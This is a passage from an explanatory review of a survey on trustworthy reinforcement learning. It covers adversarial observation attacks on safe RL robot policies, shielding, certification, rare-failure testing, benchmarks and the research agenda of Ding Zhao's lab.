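The survey's third takeaway is that machine learning, control and robotics define safety differently, and that researchers should study which definition suits which use. For example, a constrained MDP usually allows some harm, up to a limit on the average, whereas a barrier function allows none as long as its model is right.

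### Small errors in what the agent sees

In a paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, Liu and colleagues asked whether a policy that has learned to be safe stays safe when its observations are slightly wrong. They had a theoretical reason to doubt it. Suppose the cost limit is 10 and the best policy is the slow one, which has a cost of 0. Using the fast policy a quarter of the time would raise the reward from 50 to 62.5 without breaking the limit, so the slow policy can't be the best. By the same argument, if an agent can mix policies and tempting ones exist, the optimal policy always reaches the cost limit, which leaves no margin for error.

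Two attacks change only what the agent observes, within a small range around the true values. The maximum-cost attack picks the false observation expected to lead to the most cost, and the maximum-reward attack picks the one expected to lead to the most reward. The optimal policy earns the most reward possible within the limit, so if the maximum-reward attack pushes the agent's reward above that level, the agent is following what is called a tempting policy and must be breaking the limit. An operator may also fail to notice this attack, because a rising reward is a less obvious warning than a falling one.

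The tests used three simulated robots (a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant") on two tasks. In Run, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries, and incurs cost for crossing them or exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, it earns reward for following a circle but must stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. The cost limit was 5 per episode. Liu and colleagues trained each method from 5 random seeds and ran each trained policy for 50 episodes under each attack. The undefended policies came from a Lagrangian method. They trained the defended policies in the table against the maximum-cost attack, using a version of the max-min training used for robustness.

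Each cell gives average reward, then average cost.

| Task | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, reward attack | Defended, no attack | Defended, reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 506, 0.0 | 549, 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346, 0.0 | 359, 79 | 263, 0.0 | 282, 13.5 |
| Ant-Run | 703, 1.3 | 714, 121 | 615, 0.0 | 676, 5.3 |
| Car-Circle | 447, 1.3 | 296, 89 | 270, 0.0 | 248, 9.0 |
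| Drone-Circle | 707, 4.6 | 122, 20 | 310, 0.0 | 251, 11.2 |
| Ant-Circle | 187, 4.5 | 232, 81 | 122, 1.2 | 108, 9.0 |

Car-Run is the clearest case. The attack shifted each observed value by at most 0.05, which raised the cost from 0.16 to 184 and the reward from 561 to 625. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car was probably speeding for most of it. The defense kept the cost near 0 under both attacks but reduced the reward by about a tenth.

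The results are less clear in the other tasks. Without an attack, the defense cut reward from 447 to 270 in Car-Circle and by more than half in Drone-Circle. The maximum-reward attack also failed to keep reward high in those two tasks. In Drone-Circle, reward fell from 707 to 122, a drop any operator would notice. The attack relies on the agent's learned estimates of future reward, which may have been poor for the states it pushed the drone into.

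The defense did not always keep the cost under the limit of 5 either. Policies trained against the maximum-cost attack had an average cost of 3 or less under that attack, but exceeded the limit under the maximum-reward attack in five of the six tasks. Policies trained against the maximum-reward attack did somewhat better. They exceeded the limit in three of the twelve combinations of task and attack, and their highest average cost was 6.8.

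Liu and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the cost limit under the true maximum-cost attack also does so under every other attack of the same size. But the attack they implemented only approximates the true maximum, so the proof does not cover the trained policies. On the undefended Ant-Run policy, the implemented attack produced a cost of 66, while the maximum-reward attack produced 121.

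They also prove an upper limit on the damage that observation errors can do. The limit shrinks as the errors get smaller or the policy gets smoother. This supports the general advice to avoid policies that react sharply to small changes, but the limit is too loose to certify that a policy is safe. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.995 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, no policy could incur a discounted cost of more than 200. But if an observation error can shift the policy's action probabilities by up to 1%, the formula allows a cost of more than 7,000.

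The results for random noise probably matter more to most engineers than the results for attacks. Random noise of the same size as the attacks pushed the undefended policies over the limit in four of the six tasks, with average costs between 14 and 30. Noise from a real sensor could plausibly do the same. The defended policies' costs stayed below 1.5 under random noise in every task.

Attacks and defenses from ordinary robust RL worked poorly in safe RL. An attack designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible left the cost in Car-Run at 0.04, perhaps because the car drove too badly to exceed the speed limit. In Car-Circle, a defense that penalizes sharp changes in the policy did worse than no defense, with a cost of 126 under the maximum-cost attack, compared with 39 for the undefended policy. Policies trained without Lagrangian methods were also vulnerable, as CVPO's cost in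 Car-Circle rose from 0.02 to 98 under attack.

Liu and colleagues note that their training method takes a lot of computation, because it has to compute an attack whenever it collects data, and that it may be unstable on complex, high-dimensional problems. All six tasks are simulations with fairly simple robots. The results are strong evidence that success in clean simulation is a poor guide to safety with imperfect sensors, but weaker evidence that adversarial training solves the problem.

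### Safe exploration and shielding since the survey

An agent may have to learn about danger by trial and error because, as Xu and colleagues note, engineers often lack a precise description of the risks it should avoid. Their fourth takeaway is that safety is hard to ensure when risks are difficult to predict or domain knowledge is limited, and that safety during training or in a changing environment remains a wide-open problem.

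Safety during training is less of an open problem now. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a collection of possible models of the world, all consistent with what the agent knows so far. A new policy has to meet a slightly tightened limit on harm in every model. With enough models, at least one is very likely to be close to reality, so the policy very likely meets the original limit in reality too. As data come in, the models' predictions become more similar and the agent can try less cautious policies. A separate rule makes the agent gather information whenever the highest-reward policy would give it too little.

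Under their assumptions, every policy the agent runs meets the limit with high probability, and training ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. "Optimal" here means the best of the policies that the agent can reach from its starting point through a continuous chain of safe ones. The agent may never find a better policy if reaching it requires passing through unsafe ones.

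Vignola and colleagues also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tires, making 60 control decisions per second. It improved on its starting policy and stayed safe throughout, while a version that used only the average cost estimate incurred higher costs. The experiment had three runs and used neural networks instead of the statistical models in the proof.

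The method needs a bound on how wrong its initial model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. For the race car, this knowledge came from recorded drives. The method also assumes that someone resets the system after each episode. Its limit is still on expected cost, so a rare trip can still go badly. The paper leaves state-wise safety to future work. Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, also describes proofs of learning with zero constraint violations, along with applications to language models and robots.

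A shield is a program, separate from the agent, that uses a model of the environment to override the agent's unsafe actions, whatever policy the agent follows. In theory, shielding works very well when disaster must never happen. The shield blocks every action that could lead to a state from which disaster is no longer avoidable, and it never interferes with a safe policy. But in many real settings every action carries some risk, so the requirement has to be that disaster is sufficiently unlikely.

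In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that no shield can then both block every unsafe policy and leave every safe one alone. Their counterexample amounts to a car that arrives at one of two junctions with equal probability. Each junction has a safe turn and a turn that always ends in a crash, and the requirement is a crash probability of at most 50%. A policy that takes the bad turn at only one junction meets the requirement, but a policy that takes it at both does not. The shield sees only the junction where the car is. Permitting the bad turn at both junctions therefore lets the unsafe policy through, while blocking it at either one interferes with an acceptable policy. As with the car that drives fast on a quarter of its trips, the requirement covers all possible trips, so watching one trip can't show whether a policy meets it.

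The usual probabilistic shields compare each action with the safest one available and block it if it is much riskier. Heck and colleagues show that this method doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety, because risks that are acceptable one at a time accumulate. Three successive actions that each carry a 10% risk have a combined risk of about 27%.

One proposed type of shield begins by permitting only the safest actions. It then adds choices from the agent's recorded behavior one at a time, keeping each only if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the safety requirement. These shields are safe and restrict the agent less than earlier safe shields, but they need an accurate model with a finite number of states and often many records of the agent's behavior. Updating the shield between episodes preserves the safety guarantee, but updating it during an episode can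 permit an unsafe policy even when every version of the shield is safe on its own.

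## The open questions and the lab's research agenda

Xu and colleagues end their survey with four questions: how to certify and evaluate trustworthy RL, how its qualities relate to each other and to ordinary performance, how to design an agent's body and surroundings together with its policy, and how to take account of people. The first two now have a substantial literature, but on the other two the survey mostly lists work still to be done.

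### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that a policy's behavior stays within a stated bound under stated conditions. Xu and colleagues thought the existing certificates relied on overly strong assumptions and guaranteed too little. Most held only if an attacker could make no more than slight changes to each observation, and many guaranteed only that the agent would still choose the same action.

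CROP, a 2022 method by Li, Zhao and others, certifies how far an attacker can shift an agent's observation without changing its choice of action. The agent scores each action by the future reward it expects. CROP averages these scores over random noise in the observation and measures the gap between the best action and the runner-up. A wider gap gives a larger certified distance. If braking and steering score almost equally, the distance is close to zero.

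Other certificates come from programs that verify neural networks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can go forward, left or right and has an obstacle directly ahead. The verifier considers every sensor reading close to the true one and tries to prove that the robot never goes forward. It can search for a reading that makes the robot go forward, but this may take exponentially long. It can also compute a range that contains every output the network could produce for those readings. If no output in that range makes the robot go forward, the proof is complete. But the range also contains outputs that cannot occur, so a failed attempt is inconclusive, and the verifier must divide the readings into smaller sets and try again. Larger disturbances make the range looser and the proof harder,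 so certificates tend to cover only small ones.

A proof about a single decision also doesn't cover that decision's consequences. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy can pass the check at every step and still crash because small errors build up. Only three of the methods in their comparison cover more than one step. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) offers a newer, stronger certificate that guarantees a minimum for a risk-sensitive measure of total reward, but it still assumes bounded changes to the observed state.

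Xu and colleagues also wanted certificates for generalization, and gave the example of a car that trains in the countryside and then drives in a city. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues test a finished policy on a random sample of tasks, running it many times on each. For each task, they calculate a level of performance that the policy very probably exceeds. They combine these results into a lower bound on the share of new tasks where the policy will do well enough.

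Schnitzer and colleagues ran one experiment with 200 tasks, 1,000 runs per task and 99% confidence. By their formula, a policy that met the requirement on all 200 tasks would get a guarantee for about 93% of new ones. The new tasks must come from the same distribution as the sample, so tests on country roads would not certify a policy for city driving. They leave changes in the distribution to future work.

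### Testing for rare failures

A guarantee of 93% is far too weak for a car. Suppose a tester wants to be 95% confident that a policy fails in fewer than 1 in 100,000 episodes. A policy that fails at exactly that rate must then have at most a 5% chance of getting through all $n$ test runs without a failure:

$$(1-10^{-5})^n \le 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 299{,}572$$

The tester therefore needs about 300,000 runs with no failures. A single failure raises the number to about 474,000.

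Road tests are even less practical. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) put the human accident rate at about 1.5 per 100 million miles, a figure that fits fatal crashes better than accidents in general. A self-driving car would have to drive 200 million miles without an accident to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

Zhao's lab works on a shortcut called accelerated evaluation, which often uses importance sampling. The simulator produces dangerous conditions more often than reality does, and the tester corrects for this afterward. If $p$ gives the real probabilities of the conditions $X$ and $\tilde p$ the simulator's, the estimated failure rate is

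$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_i)}{\tilde p(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[X_i \text{ causes a failure}]$$

If skidding trucks are 1,000 times as common in the simulator as on real roads, each crash they cause counts as a thousandth of a crash. With a well-chosen simulator distribution $\tilde p$, the number of runs needed grows only with powers of $\log(1/\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true failure rate, instead of with $1/\mu$.

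Arief and colleagues prove that a poor choice can be dangerous. Suppose sideways gusts follow a standard normal distribution, and a car leaves its lane if a gust from the left exceeds 4 or a gust from the right exceeds 3. The true failure rate is about 1 in 720. A tester who knows only about the danger from the left centers the simulated gusts on 4. Strong gusts from the right then almost never occur, and the estimate settles near 1 in 32,000, more than 40 times too low. The results also look consistent, so the tester has no reason to suspect an error.

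Their remedy, Deep-PrAE, trains a classifier to mark a region containing every failure and usually some harmless cases. It then finds the most likely failures in each part of the region and simulates conditions around all of them. This produces an upper bound on the failure rate, which a weak classifier makes more pessimistic but not wrong. The guarantee holds only if, roughly, making conditions more severe never turns a failure into a success. The tester must also know how often each condition occurs in reality, because the correction depends on it.

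Researchers were still working on efficient testing in late 2026. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) concentrates tests near the boundary between success and failure, which makes testing about twice as efficient. If the evidence is unclear, the system can return no decision, and a conventional controller serves as the fallback. *CORE-RL* (2026) evaluates the probability that a policy both survives its task and stays within its safety limits, without needing access to the policy's internals.

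### Benchmarks

Xu and colleagues find three faults in the benchmarks of 2022. The simulated tasks are too simple and too unlike the real world. The benchmarks' creators fix the tasks and parameters in advance, so the tests lack variety and may reflect the creators' biases. And randomly drawn tests rarely produce a catastrophe, so they underestimate risk.

*SafeBench* (Chejian Xu, Wenhao Ding and colleagues, 2022) mainly addresses the lack of variety and the rarity of dangerous events. A joint project of Zhao's and Li's groups, it tests driving software in the CARLA simulator. It covers eight types of situation that lead to crashes, from a list by the US road safety agency, with ten routes for each. Four algorithms generate difficult versions, for instance by changing where a cyclist starts or how a nearby car moves, resulting in 2,352 tests.

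SafeBench's tests are deliberately hard and are not weighted by how often each situation occurs, so its collision rate does not estimate the rate on real roads. Its overall score is a weighted sum of ten measures, including collisions and acceleration, so a smooth ride can partly offset crashes.

The lab's other main contribution is DSRL, a collection of data for offline safe RL, where an agent learns from recorded behavior without having to experiment. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced it, and other researchers have adopted it. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses DSRL and describes its 38 tasks in robot control, navigation and driving. Many of these tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks from 2023. According to *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory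 Classification* (2024), some of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks require two simple robots to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and others require five robots with more complex bodies to obey a speed limit.

Robust Gymnasium followed in 2025 as a benchmark for robustness. In its fifth takeaway, the survey had called for a standard environment and procedure that could support many kinds of evaluation, but researchers have instead built separate benchmarks for different qualities. Marzari and colleagues still found no standard benchmark for verifying behavior over many steps.

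### Trade-offs and overlaps

Xu and colleagues hypothesize that every gain in trustworthiness may reduce performance. The evidence for this differs between robustness, safety and generalizability.

When tempting policies exist, staying within the cost limit by definition means giving up some reward. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that accepts a cost limit as an input. The higher they set the limit, the more reward the agent earned in every environment they tried.

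Experiments also support the claim about robustness. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained against attacks earned less reward than undefended ones in all six tasks when there was no attack. SafeBench's developers likewise found a trade-off between driving well in ordinary traffic and in dangerous situations. Both results come from simulation and a few training methods, so they do not show how much of the loss is unavoidable.

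The claim about generalizability has the least support. Xu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained on many tasks may do worse on each because a network has limited capacity, but they cite no evidence. In Moeini and colleagues' experiments, network size made little difference to their own method but mattered a good deal to a rival one. Domain randomization is a more likely cause of the loss because it forces a single policy to compromise, though online adaptation can reduce that compromise.

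The survey's other hypothesis is that robustness, safety and generalizability overlap. For example, an agent that is safe only in familiar surroundings is not really safe. Moeini and colleagues tested this connection directly. Their agent adapts to a new task by using a record of its earlier episodes as an extra input, with no change to its network. In one experiment, it had to cross a 9-by-9 grid with 25 hidden obstacles. The obstacles and the goal were mostly near the center, where the agent starts, during training, but mostly near the edges during testing.

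The training method is a variant of the Lagrangian method that penalizes episodes above the cost limit but gives no credit for those below it. Over successive episodes in new tasks, the agent earned more reward and caused less harm, and it kept almost every episode within the limit.

Some of the competing methods learned to earn more reward in the new tasks without becoming safer, so it makes sense to measure how well reward and safety each generalize. The agent still has to hit some obstacles to learn where they are, and all the tests were simulations.

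Xu and colleagues also ask whether robustness, safety and generalizability conflict with each other, but their hypotheses concern only overlaps and lost performance. A conflict seems likely during adaptation, because an agent in a new environment has to explore and a strict safety limit restricts exploration. Moeini and colleagues' agent explored more cautiously under lower limits and received less reward. The survey's eighth takeaway, that these relationships need more research, still applies.

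### Designing the body and the surroundings

The first two questions take the robot's hardware as given. Xu and colleagues' third question is whether engineers should design the hardware and the policy together. If $b$ stands for the body, the robust objective would become

$$\max_{b,\,\pi}\ \min_{U \in \mathcal{U}}\ J(\pi, b, U)$$

Improving an agent's physical design can ease the trade-off between safety and reward. A car with stronger brakes, for example, can drive faster and still stop in time, so more policies meet the same safety limit.

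The survey describes three approaches, all tested in simulation. Agrim Gupta and colleagues evolved a population of robot bodies while each robot learned to control its own. David Ha adjusted a body's dimensions during training. Ye Yuan and colleagues trained neural networks that first modify the body and then control it. Most such methods outperformed agents with fixed bodies.

Better task performance is not evidence of trustworthiness. Xu and colleagues expect co-designed robots to adapt better and withstand damage and attacks, but they present no experiments that test this. They also list practical obstacles, including the lack of an easy-to-use simulator for modular robots and of models for training the whole machine efficiently. In their ninth takeaway, they describe the area as wide open.

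Zhao's lab has shown interest in the subject. The CMU Safe AI Lab website lists "Environment Co-Evolving AI Generalists" as the topic of Peide Huang, one of the survey's lead authors. Zhao's biography on CPS-VO, a website for research on cyber-physical systems, mentions designing cities, buildings and infrastructure together with autonomous machines. Both pages describe research interests and report no results.

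### People

Xu and colleagues' fourth question covers the extrinsic side of trustworthiness, the agent's relationship with people. The first problem is modeling them. In inverse RL, an agent infers what people want from their actions, but most methods assume that people act almost optimally, which they often don't.

The survey describes several alternatives. One treats mistakes as random, so that people choose better actions more often but not always:

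$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions are worth 10 and 9 and $\beta$ is 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time. Other models assume that people weigh losses and gains differently, or that they act sensibly on mistaken beliefs. A driver who brakes very early could be making a random error, avoiding risk or acting on a belief that the road is icy. Each explanation implies something different about how the driver would want a self-driving car to behave.

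Xu and colleagues discuss differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a trained system. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. Apart from a small allowance, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, or about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1. They observe that a patient has no way to know which value of $\varepsilon$ is suitable. On ethics and fairness, they mention work on harmful behavior in video games and call for regulation as well as technical methods.

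The tenth takeaway is that all these subjects need more work. The CMU Safe AI Lab lists members who work on fairness and privacy-preserving learning. Mengdi Xu, now at Tsinghua University, includes preference-aligned RL among her research topics.

The survey's decision to leave explainability for the outlook is debatable. A 2025 framework by Nagib for RL in wireless networks places it among the main pillars of trustworthiness. One practical reason to do so is that an engineer who does not know why a policy passed its tests can't easily judge where it will fail. But a policy can be robust, safe and generalizable without anyone understanding it, and whether an explanation is good depends on who receives it.

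It may be best to include explanations for engineers in the survey's intrinsic scope and leave out explanations for passengers or patients. Marzari and colleagues describe methods that map the inputs for which a policy chooses unsafe actions. On an aircraft collision-avoidance problem, an exact map took 6,352 seconds to compute, while a probabilistic method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. Such a map would fit within the intrinsic scope because it helps explain the policy to an engineer without any model of human psychology.

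### When the reward is wrong

A more serious objection is that the survey assumes human preferences are already settled. The car in the earlier example earns one point for every second of progress along its route. Ignoring discounting, a ten-minute trip earns 600 points and the same trip at half the speed earns 1,200, so the car learns to drive very slowly. It may do so reliably in bad weather, without collisions and in every city, and so satisfy all three of the survey's definitions without doing what anyone wanted.

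In their defense, Xu and colleagues state the assumption openly, and a survey has to limit its scope. They also cover false rewards as part of robustness. For example, they cite a model by Tom Everitt and colleagues that separates the true reward from the one the agent observes, and a method by Jingkang Wang and colleagues that estimates how often one reward appears in place of another.

These defenses only partly answer the objection. Wang and colleagues' method treats the observed reward as a distorted version of a correct signal and tries to recover that signal. The crawling car's reward signal is exactly what the designer wrote, so no amount of data from it will reveal the mistake. The missing information has to come from people, so the survey's discussion of human modeling matters more to robustness and safety than its place in the outlook suggests.

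Work from 2026 has the same limitation. Schnitzer and colleagues' certificate applies to whatever measure of performance the user chooses, so even the crawling car could be certified. Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a cost signal and a suitable limit, and that it does not remove the risk posed by hazards nobody has modeled.

### The lab's agenda

The four questions have much in common with the interests of Zhao's lab. According to the lab's website, Zhao previously worked on the accelerated evaluation of automated vehicles at the University of Michigan. Zhao held a CAREER grant from the US National Science Foundation from June 2021 to May 2026. CPS-VO describes the grant's aim as developing efficient methods for evaluating AI systems, including RL systems, whose failures are rare but serious. The survey cites the lab's own Deep-PrAE in its discussion of how to test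 for rare catastrophes.

Zhao's profile at Carnegie Mellon University also lists the survey's three pillars among his aims. By 2026, the lab's website listed four projects. "Trustworthy AI Generalist", on generalization to unseen environments, and "AI Safety", on decisions under critical constraints, correspond closely to two of the pillars, but robustness has no project of its own. "Critical Digital Twins" uses generative AI where data are scarce, and "Physical AI" applies AI to transportation and healthcare.

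Xu and colleagues present their questions as a program for the whole field, and none of these documents describes the survey as the lab's plan. The connection between the survey's questions and the lab's agenda is inferred from their shared subjects and the survey's authorship. The grant began 15 months before the survey appeared, so the survey may reflect the lab's existing agenda at least as much as it shaped later work.
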